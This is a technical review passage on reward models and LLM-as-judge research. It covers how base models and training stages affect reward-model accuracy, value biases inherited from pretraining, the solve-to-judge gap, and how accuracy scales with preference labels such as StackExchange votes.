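Better evidence comes from changing one base model while keeping the labels fixed. Ahrabian and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a chatbot that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama-3.1-8B. Ai2 released a copy of the model after each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers; DPO on preference pairs; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ahrabian and colleagues made a reward model from each copy, using the same HelpSteer2 ratings.

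| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to imitate answers, raised the average by 11.3 points. The gains were mostly in hard chat and safety, since the pretrained model was already nearly as good on ordinary chat. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute these gains to heavy exposure to related examples. If those examples included refusals of harmful requests, the model would have learned directly what a good answer looks like in the safety section, which is more specific than general understanding.

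The two later stages lowered the average by 3 to 5%, mostly because of the reasoning section. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training focused on human preferences may slightly damage other abilities. They were surprised that the last stage, which was meant to improve maths, didn't help with reasoning, but they note that only 31% of the pairs in that section are about maths. Reward models that they trained on pairs fell by a similar amount, from 62.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 58.6 and 58.8 after the later stages. These results come from one chatbot, so other developers' preference training may not have the same effect.

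In *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers added an extra stage of their own before training on preference labels. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 400,000 pairs of answers. In the first stage, they hid the labels and trained the model to write both answers, one after the other. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability of the two answers together, which splits into two parts:

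$$-\log \pi(y_a, y_b \mid x) = -\log \pi(y_a \mid x) - \log \pi(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

In the first stage, Wang and colleagues trained the model to answer a prompt, as in ordinary training, and also to predict another answer to the same prompt after reading the first. They expected the second task to teach the model how answers can differ. In the second stage, they used the preference labels to train the model to output "A" or "B" for the better answer.

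GRAM scored 85.1 on RewardBench. A generative reward model that learned from the same labels without the extra stage scored 80.0, and a scalar reward model scored 74.1. On the dataset's own test pairs the differences were much smaller (70.4%, 66.8% and 69.3%), so most of the benefit was on unfamiliar data. The extra stage was not responsible for the whole gain, because GRAM also used label smoothing. This changes the target for the labelled answer from a probability of 1 to, in this case, 0.9. The loss then becomes the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the gap between the scores:

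$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

Δ is the score for the labelled answer minus the score for the other one. Without the penalty, training could keep lowering the loss by increasing Δ. The penalty makes the loss on a single pair lowest when Δ is about 2.2, which discourages extreme confidence in labels that may be wrong. The RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points when Wang and colleagues removed the first stage but kept the smoothing, and by 1.9 points when they kept the first stage but removed the part about predicting the second answer.

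The first stage helped most when its answers resembled the ones the reward model would later judge. Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% with no first stage, 67.4% when the first stage contained no summaries, 71.6% when it contained some, and 74.7% when it contained only summaries. Familiarity with the type of answer seems to account for part of the benefit, but a first stage without summaries still raised accuracy by about 11 points.

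They also tried leaving out the labelled stage. The resulting model often failed to give a usable verdict, so they added a short cue to the input to force it to choose. They report that it then performed comparably to the full version. The extra training had used no preference labels, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned from Meta's preference data. This weakens the result as evidence for elicitation, because the extra training may simply have made that earlier learning easier to use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* avoids this problem by starting from pretrained-only models.

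### Values that come with the base model

A base model may also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with understanding. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. They used questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, so researchers get a complete ranking without having to choose which answers to test. Earlier work used this method on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built from Llama to versions of "Freedom".

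To see whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "family"). They asked for the best or greatest thing in 27 ways and the worst thing in another 27. On the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would rank them highly on both kinds of question.

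The difference was moderate (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). It was also one of degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups' top ten, by an average of 5 to 0 for the Gemma models and 3.7 to 2.3 for the Llama models. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on the positive questions, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction on both sets of questions, so it may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly more than a moral view.

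The agency and communion difference was already present before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern, including the reversal, in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words as answers. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it can't have come entirely from the developers' preference training.

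### A reward from two language models

Christian and colleagues also extracted a reward directly from these probabilities, with no preference labels. They used a result from reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn a high reward *r*, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π₁ is the original and π₂ is the best possible trained model, then:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

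The number β sets how much the reward counts compared with the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. DPO's implicit reward comes from the same equation. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, the equation holds for any two language models, even if neither was developed from the other. We can therefore treat Llama as if it were Gemma trained on some reward, and calculate that reward.

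The raw formula gives too much weight to changes in very unlikely tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm is only 1.1, although a user would notice this change and not the first. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.44 for the common token and almost zero for the rare one. To check the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". Using the weighted score, they correctly identified those words as the ones that had changed.

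They then calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. Among more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest as the greatest thing ever, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Larger models may have better general understanding, but that does not seem to make their values more alike.

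A high score from this kind of reward means only that Llama is more likely than Gemma to give that answer. The reward could not replace a reward model trained to recognise good answers, but it shows that the two base models start with different preferences, which training on labels may or may not change.

### How long the difference lasts

Christian and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same settings and preference pairs for both, and examined the models every 1,000 training steps. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking.

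The labels did have some effect. The Gemma reward model came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly, while the Llama one did the same for communion words such as "families". The labels seem to have narrowed the difference between the two models without eliminating it.

A second set of experiments varied the source and number of pairs. Using a different dataset made little difference, but adding more pairs reduced the gap. Christian and colleagues estimate that largely removing it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset.

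Gemma and Llama reward models from another research group still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues' training method could have had a similar effect, since it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training the whole model might remove the difference sooner.

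One likely reason the original ranking persists is that few preference pairs test it. A reward model can closely fit labels that favour correct code over buggy code, or a clear explanation over a confused one, without changing how it ranks love and freedom. RewardBench would be unlikely to reveal the difference for the same reason, and all ten reward models in the first experiment were among its top 40.

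One-word answers are an artificial test, and it is not yet clear how much these differences affect scores for full-length answers. Christian and colleagues say that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns. If the differences carry over to full-length answers, choosing a base model for its accuracy also means choosing its values. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, a developer who replaced Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2.5-3B would have gained between 3 and 14 points on RewardBench, depending on the training method. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the new reward model would also score answers about relationships higher and answers about individual achievement lower, even if the preference labels stayed the same.

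## Must a judge be able to solve the task it judges?

Developers often choose a prompted judge because it does well on question-answering benchmarks, assuming that a model that can answer a question can also mark other answers to it. This assumption combines the claim that models that answer better also judge better with the claim that any one model judges best on the questions it can answer itself. The first claim can be true when the second is false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and misjudges 10 answers, while another answers 50 correctly and misjudges 30. The model that answers more questions correctly is also the better judge. But if each model misjudges equally often on questions it can and can't answer, knowing that it can answer a question doesn't help predict whether its verdict is right.

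### Are better answerers better judges?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 language models both as answerers and as judges, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference for both rankings. For the first, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on prompts from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 prompts, many of them open-ended) and Arena-Hard (500 harder, more technical prompts). For the second, the 15 models judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers measured how closely their choices agreed with GPT-4o's, after correcting for chance.

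They call the correlation between the two rankings generation-evaluation consistency. It was 0.84 on AlpacaEval, 0.97 on Arena-Hard (0.96 in the paper's introduction), and 0.94 on WildBench, which has a more even mix of prompts.

These figures depend on a filter. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which it contradicted itself, which removed 58% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. Without the filter, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. Filtering makes sense because labels that GPT-4o more or less guessed can't be used to measure how well a model judges. But the remaining pairs have clearer differences, so the higher figures may not apply when a developer needs a judge to choose between two similar drafts.

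The correlation also depends on which model serves as the standard. When each of the 15 models replaced GPT-4o in that role, the correlations were generally much lower, especially with small models such as Llama 3 8B, although Llama 3 70B still gave about 0.9 on Arena-Hard. A weak model's labels are noisy, which would lower the correlation even if answering and judging were closely linked.

A bigger problem is that a model may rank higher because it prefers the same answers as the model grading it. Liu and colleagues turned 2,671 of the Arena-Hard comparisons into a benchmark for judges and scored 23 models on it, first against GPT-4o's labels and then against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With the switch to Claude's labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from tenth to first, and an earlier version of GPT-4o fell from second to joint seventh. In the main experiment, GPT-4o determined how models ranked at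 both answering and judging, so a model with similar preferences would have risen in both rankings, whether or not it was better at either task.

Human votes on Chatbot Arena give a more independent check. The 23 models' ranking as judges correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with their style-adjusted Arena ranking. But IFEval, which involves no judging and tests whether models follow precise instructions that software can check, correlated at 0.92 with the same Arena ranking. The link between answering and judging may therefore come mostly from general capability, which improves both.

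The correlation between answering and judging also depends on comparing models of very different strength. In the published Arena-Hard scores, it is about 0.89 across all 23 models. Among the 12 best answerers it is only about 0.36, or 0.56 without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked second as an answerer and tenth as a judge. Estimates from so few models are rough, but developers usually choose a judge from a group of strong models like these, where answering ability seems to be a poor guide to judging ability.

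A model can also be much better than another at answering questions without being a much better judge. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models as prompted judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. On three tests of knowledge, maths and science, the DeepSeek model answered 70% of questions correctly and the Qwen model 50%. When they judged pairs of answers to those questions, the DeepSeek model's lead shrank to four points (64% against 60%). On RewardBench, which includes chat and safety, it scored four points lower than Qwen.

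### Does a model judge best what it can answer?

The second claim needs data on individual questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from seven datasets, then decide whether three weaker models had answered the same questions correctly. For each question they recorded three yes-or-no variables:

- *G*: the judge's own answer was right.
- *J*: the judge's verdict on the weaker model's answer was right.
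- *A*: the weaker model's answer was right.

At first sight, *G* made a large difference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge on the questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the others. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of right answers that the judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are right.

Most of this difference could arise without the judge using any knowledge. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so the weaker model usually gets them right too. Judges also tend to accept answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 405B accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Even a judge that accepts every answer without reading it would score higher on the questions it can answer. If the weaker model is right on 90% of those questions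 and 20% of the rest, this judge has an F1 of 95 on the first group and 33 on the second.

Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how closely *G* and *J* are related after removing the part that *A* can account for:

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

Each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. In a made-up case where the correlation is 0.40 between *G* and *J*, 0.45 between *G* and *A*, and 0.60 between *J* and *A*, the partial correlation is only 0.18.

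The researchers' main results cover 11 judges on three datasets. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, which had by far the most questions, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The test on the writing dataset was slightly different, because the judge's own "answer" was a choice between two chatbots' replies, and it then had to check another model's choice.

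Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability. This seems too strong, because a modest correlation between two yes-or-no variables can go with a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and gets 80% of its verdicts right. An ordinary correlation of 0.28 would then mean that about 87% of its verdicts are right on questions it can answer, and about 63% on questions it can't. A partial correlation can't be converted into accuracies this directly, but the example suggests that the judge's own knowledge could still matter a good deal.

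### The solve-to-judge gap

Sun and colleagues measured how often models fail to use what they know. They define the solve-to-judge gap as the share of problems that a model misjudges among those it can solve:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{wrong verdict} \mid \text{correct solution})$$

Twelve models judged pairs of answers to questions from PPE, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. On questions the models could solve themselves, their average error rate as judges ranged from 14% for the best model to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Guessing would give 50%, so the Qwen model was closer to guessing than to perfect judging on these questions.

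In one of their examples of this failure, the question states that the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The Qwen model solved the problem correctly, but as a judge it approved an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and criticised the correct one.

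Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. GPQA, one of the three tests, has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the Qwen model scored 32%. If it could solve some questions and picked answers at random for the rest, it could solve only about 9%, and most of its correct answers were lucky. We wouldn't expect it to judge those questions well. Luck is a much less likely explanation on MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, and there the same model still misjudged 34% of the problems it had solved.

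The published figures also allow a comparison between solved and unsolved problems. Overall judging accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the two groups, so the last column below can be calculated from those figures.

| Judge | Test | Problems solved (%) | Verdicts right when solved (%) | Verdicts right when unsolved (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 52.7 | 66.3 | 57 |
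| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 32.0 | 55.5 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MMLU-Pro | 81.6 | 83.2 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA | 71.7 | 75.5 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH | 91.2 | 93.1 | 94 |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, both models judged more accurately on problems they could solve, and the gap was much larger for the stronger model. On GPQA questions it couldn't solve, the stronger model judged correctly less than half the time, although that figure rests on at most about 145 questions. It may have preferred answers that made the same mistake it did. On MATH, being able to solve the problem made almost no difference. The stronger model failed too few MATH problems for its figure to mean much, but the Qwen model failed a third of them and still judged 68% of those pairs correctly, so it could apparently detect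 some bad solutions to problems it couldn't solve.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when asked to evaluate. Inconsistent criteria may also contribute. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Their preferences became substantially more consistent when they first wrote one set of criteria for the question and used it for every pair.

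### What happens when the judge has an answer to compare with

To find out how many errors come from not knowing the answer, Sun and colleagues put the true answer in the judge's prompt. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 94.5% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which removed more than four-fifths of its errors. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.6%. The smaller model still misjudged about one pair in six even when given the correct answer, so missing knowledge explains only some of its errors. Only the larger models converged on about 95%, although the paper says that all of them did.

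People who need a judge rarely have the correct answer. Lin and colleagues tried giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. Their standard prompt already told the judge to solve the question before giving a verdict, but the judge wrote this reference answer before seeing anyone else's.

The partial correlation between answering and judging rose by 0.35 on average, but this doesn't show that the verdicts improved. If a judge checks only whether an answer matches its own, its verdict is right whenever its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts any answer that repeats its mistake. Such a judge would have a high correlation however many questions it got wrong.

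On MMLU-Pro, the reference made judges more accurate if they could answer more than about half of the questions, and less accurate if they couldn't. The biggest gain was on wrong answers to questions that the judge had answered correctly, where the judges' scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the standard prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with the reference. Verdicts got worse on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly. Lin and colleagues recommend the method only for judges that are good at answering questions in the relevant field, and note that the 50% threshold will vary between datasets.

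Sun and colleagues trained a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to rely on its own solutions. For each of 20,000 preference pairs, the model had to solve the problem and then compare the two candidate answers. It received half of its reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. They also tried each half of the reward alone.

| Reward during training | Solve-to-judge gap (%) | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers (%) |
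|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.3 | 56.7 |
| Correct solution only | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4 | 62.5 |
| Both | 21.1 | 65.5 |

The full method cut the gap by 16.2 percentage points, or a little over two-fifths. Rewarding solutions alone made the model a worse judge than it was before training, so practice at solving problems doesn't necessarily improve judging. Rewarding both solutions and verdicts worked better than rewarding verdicts alone, which suggests that the base model had abilities that training on verdicts alone left unused. This supports elicitation as the explanation, although the solution reward may also have taught the model to solve more problems.

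### Is it easier to check an answer than to produce one?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only one multiplication to confirm that 89 and 97 work. Liu and colleagues cite research by Song and colleagues that found verification easier than generation on certain tasks. A model that is better at checking than at answering could in principle improve by training on its own judgments.

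*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) makes what looks like the opposite claim, that models can generate what they fail to understand. Its definition compares models with people. Let *g* be performance at generating answers to a task *t*, and *u* performance at understanding them, measured for example by choosing the right answer from a list. Then the paradox holds for the task if:

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

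Here ε is a reasonably large margin, meaning that a person who generates answers as well as the model would understand them considerably better. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at producing answers but worse than people at choosing the right one. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

Checking could still be easier than generating. A model could be better at choosing than at generating on every task and still fit the definition, as long as the gap was even bigger for people.

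Choosing the right answer also gets harder as the wrong options become more plausible. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the other summaries were clearly off-topic and 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people were consistently accurate. Researchers can make the choice as hard as they like by changing the wrong options, whereas a model writing its own summary only has to produce one of many acceptable ones. We therefore can't say in general whether generating or evaluating is harder for a model.

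*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to judges. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, an older Google model, answered 905 trivia questions and marked other models' answers. On questions they had answered correctly themselves, the paper reports a marking accuracy of 80 to 90%, but its table of right and wrong verdicts gives 77 to 79%. On questions they had got wrong, they still accepted most of the right answers (73% for GPT-3.5, 78% for GPT-4 and 89% for PaLM-2).

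Oh and colleagues regard these acceptances as unfaithful because the verdict contradicts the judge's own answer. But the judge may have recognised an answer it couldn't recall, as people often do. The rest of their data suggests different explanations for different models. PaLM-2 rejected only 16% of wrong answers even on questions it had answered correctly, so its high acceptance rate mostly reflects a tendency to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. GPT-4 rejected 80% of wrong answers on questions it had answered correctly. It accepted 78% of right answers whether or not it had answered the question correctly, which looks more like recognition, though there were only 45 right answers to questions it had missed.

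These models are now old, but newer results fit the same conditions. Checking is likely to be easier when an answer contains the evidence needed to test it, such as the steps of a calculation, or when the judge can recognise a fact it failed to recall. The Qwen model's results on MATH are consistent with this. Questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA more often depend on facts that a judge can't confirm from the answer alone, and the Qwen model's verdicts were near chance on the ones it couldn't solve. Failures like those in the generative AI paradox are most likely when a wrong answer is long or its error is subtle, and when the judge assesses how the answer looks without working from its own solution.

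All of this assumes that the task has a right answer. It is less clear what "solving" a request for a poem would mean. When Sun and colleagues trained on subjective prompts, they had no answer key for the model's own solutions, so they scored them with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the reward for solving therefore came from a model that had itself learned from preference labels.

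## How much do more preference labels buy?

Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' work, so developers have good reason to ask how much accuracy more labels would add. The answer is also evidence about whether the labels mostly elicit what the base model already represents or the reward model is fitted to them. If they mostly elicit, a few thousand should be nearly enough.

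### The gain from doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers fitted a formula to the reward models they had trained on helpfulness labels:

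$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of preference pairs. The researchers don't state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in their paper they give log 64 as about 4.2, which is true only for natural logarithms. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, doubling the labels adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5 points.

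The two teams therefore measured almost the same gain from more labels. They rank labels and model size differently because Stiennon and colleagues gained more than three times as much from size. The most likely reason for that larger gain is the data. When Anthropic's researchers trained their own models on the summary comparisons, the smooth trend disappeared, and the results changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suspect this is connected to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' seven models span that range, so their average of 1.8 points probably includes the jump. Noisier labels are a less likely reason. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labellers 63% of the time, against 77% for Stiennon and colleagues, but noise should also have shrunk the measured gain from labels, which was almost the same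 for both teams.

At 1.1 points per doubling, five more points would take about 23 times as many labels, or 1.5 million instead of 65,000. The trend must also flatten at some point, because noisy labels limit how high agreement can go, but it isn't clear where. As Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Meta's Llama 2 team still saw accuracy rise with 2.9 million examples.

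All these figures measure agreement with new labels from the same source as the training labels. That agreement would rise whether the models were fitting the labels or slowly learning to evaluate answers, so only tests on labels from other sources can distinguish the two.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran such tests on a much larger scale by using existing labels: visitors' up and down votes on answers on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen answer, which gave about 15 million pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, apparently the pretrained-only versions, on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and a single pass through the data.

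StackExchange was chosen over Reddit and Quora after a comparison of 7B models, each trained on 800,000 preference pairs from one forum. The StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. Topic mattered much less than forum. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3, even though RewardBench also covers chat, safety and code. It's hard to see how votes on mathematics could teach a model about those other subjects, so this result favours elicitation, the view that labels draw out abilities the model already has. The differences between forums show that label quality still matters.

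Wang and colleagues then tracked the loss on 12 test sets from other sources as training went on. They sorted most of their results into three groups.

| Kind of test | What the pairs contain | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A good answer against a well-written one that is off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong | Loss falls at all three sizes |
| Objective | A right and a wrong answer in maths, coding, knowledge or following precise instructions | 1.5B doesn't improve; 7B improves slightly on two tests and gets worse on harder ones; 72B improves on all |
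| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, expert labels or GPT-4's labels | No lasting improvement at any size |

Where the loss fell, it roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied it by the same factor.

The objective results are the best evidence of where accuracy comes from. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the largest consistently became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It probably didn't learn the facts from the votes, because the 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. It seems more likely that all three models learned from the votes to favour correct answers, and that only the 72B model had enough knowledge from pretraining to benefit on the harder tests.

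A reward model's loss can rise while its choices stay the same. Suppose a model picks the labelled answer in 65% of pairs. Its loss is about 0.65 if every score gap is 0.62, and 1.10 if every gap is 3. A model that only grew more confident during training would therefore look worse on a noisy test. This can't be the whole explanation for the subjective results, because Wang and colleagues also rescaled the gaps in one version of the test, and more pairs still didn't help.

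### Length first, content later

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests reward a style that WorldPM had learned to value less. To check, they combined the reward model's score gap *D* with the differences in style *Z* between the two answers (length, and the number of lists, headings and bold phrases):

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

They fit the weights α and β to the labels in each test. In effect, this gives every reward model the length bonus or penalty that best matches that test's labels, so the model's own bias toward longer or shorter answers no longer helps or hurts its result.

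The adjustment changed little for the expert labels, which came from trained annotators following guidelines. It made a large difference for the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with model size and training. After the adjustment, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B one, though it still did slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. The larger model's weaker preference for long answers had hidden some of the benefit of size. Wang and colleagues could not explain why more pairs still did not help, but they suspect further conflicts of taste.

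Very early in training, WorldPM chose the upvoted answer in 82% of held-out StackExchange pairs where that answer was longer and in 57% of pairs where it was shorter. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

A model that followed length alone would have scored 100% and 0%, so WorldPM was already using other features at the start. But it leaned strongly toward longer answers, picking them in 82% of the first group and 43% of the second. Longer answers win more often on StackExchange, so a bonus for length is an easy way to lower the loss. Once the model has learned that bonus, most of the remaining errors are in pairs where the shorter answer won. To lower the loss further, the model has to find features that work on both groups, and it seems to have used most of the 15 million pairs to learn them.

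More labels should therefore reduce a model's dependence on length where something else predicts the votes better, but they won't remove a preference for length that the voters share. Throughout training, WorldPM's choices correlated more closely with length than the votes did, although the correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models. Wang and colleagues interpret the excess as over-reliance on style. Random errors in the votes may explain some of it, because they weaken the votes' correlation with everything, including length. Even a perfect evaluator's choices could therefore correlate more closely with length than the votes do.

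Another experiment supports the explanation based on style. WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are graded by a language model. The answers it chose got shorter as training went on. The 72B model's results peaked on AlpacaEval after 600,000 pairs but kept improving on Arena-Hard until about 10 million. Arena-Hard's judge, unlike AlpacaEval's, is instructed to value concise answers.

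### Labels and model size together

Wang and colleagues also trained the 7B and 72B models on conventional preference datasets, with and without the StackExchange stage first. The results without that stage let us compare the effects of more labels and a larger model on the same tests. The small dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 pairs, and the large one, from the open-source project RLHFlow, has about 800,000. The scores are style-adjusted accuracies on three parts of PPE.

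| Test | Base model | 7,000 labels | 800,000 labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 7B | 63.6 | 68.0 | 4.4 |
| | 72B | 70.2 | 79.0 | 8.8 |
| MATH | 7B | 71.0 | 79.0 | 7.9 |
| | 72B | 69.9 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| Human votes | 7B | 63.3 | 66.2 | 2.9 |
| | 72B | 64.8 | 68.1 | 3.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the larger dataset helped the 72B model twice as much as the 7B one. A simple model of judging would predict something like this. Suppose a reward model can tell which answer is right in a share *k* of pairs, uses that knowledge in a share *u* of those, and guesses otherwise. Then:

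$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}ku$$

If *k* depends on the base model and *u* on the labels, their effects multiply, so better labels raise the score more for a model with more knowledge. The 7B model's improvement corresponds to a 33% rise in *u*. The same rise would add 6.6 points to the 72B model's score, most of the 8.8 points it gained.

The human votes show a similar but much smaller interaction. The larger model was only 1.4 points better with few labels and 2.0 points better with many. Noise in the votes accounts for some of this. A larger model's knowledge also doesn't help much in predicting which of two acceptable answers a visitor will prefer.

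On MATH, size alone didn't help. With only the 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels, the 72B model scored 69.9 and the 7B model 71.0, although the larger model is presumably much better at solving the problems. When Wang and colleagues put the StackExchange stage before the same labels, the 72B model rose to 77.2 and the 7B model only to 71.6. The larger model apparently had the ability to judge mathematics, but training on HelpSteer2 alone hadn't elicited it. This is good evidence for elicitation, though the elicitation needs suitable labels.

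The StackExchange stage added 4.8 points to the 72B model on MMLU-Pro when followed by training on 7,000 conventional labels, but only 0.3 points when followed by training on 800,000. The forum votes and the conventional labels therefore seem to have been partly interchangeable.

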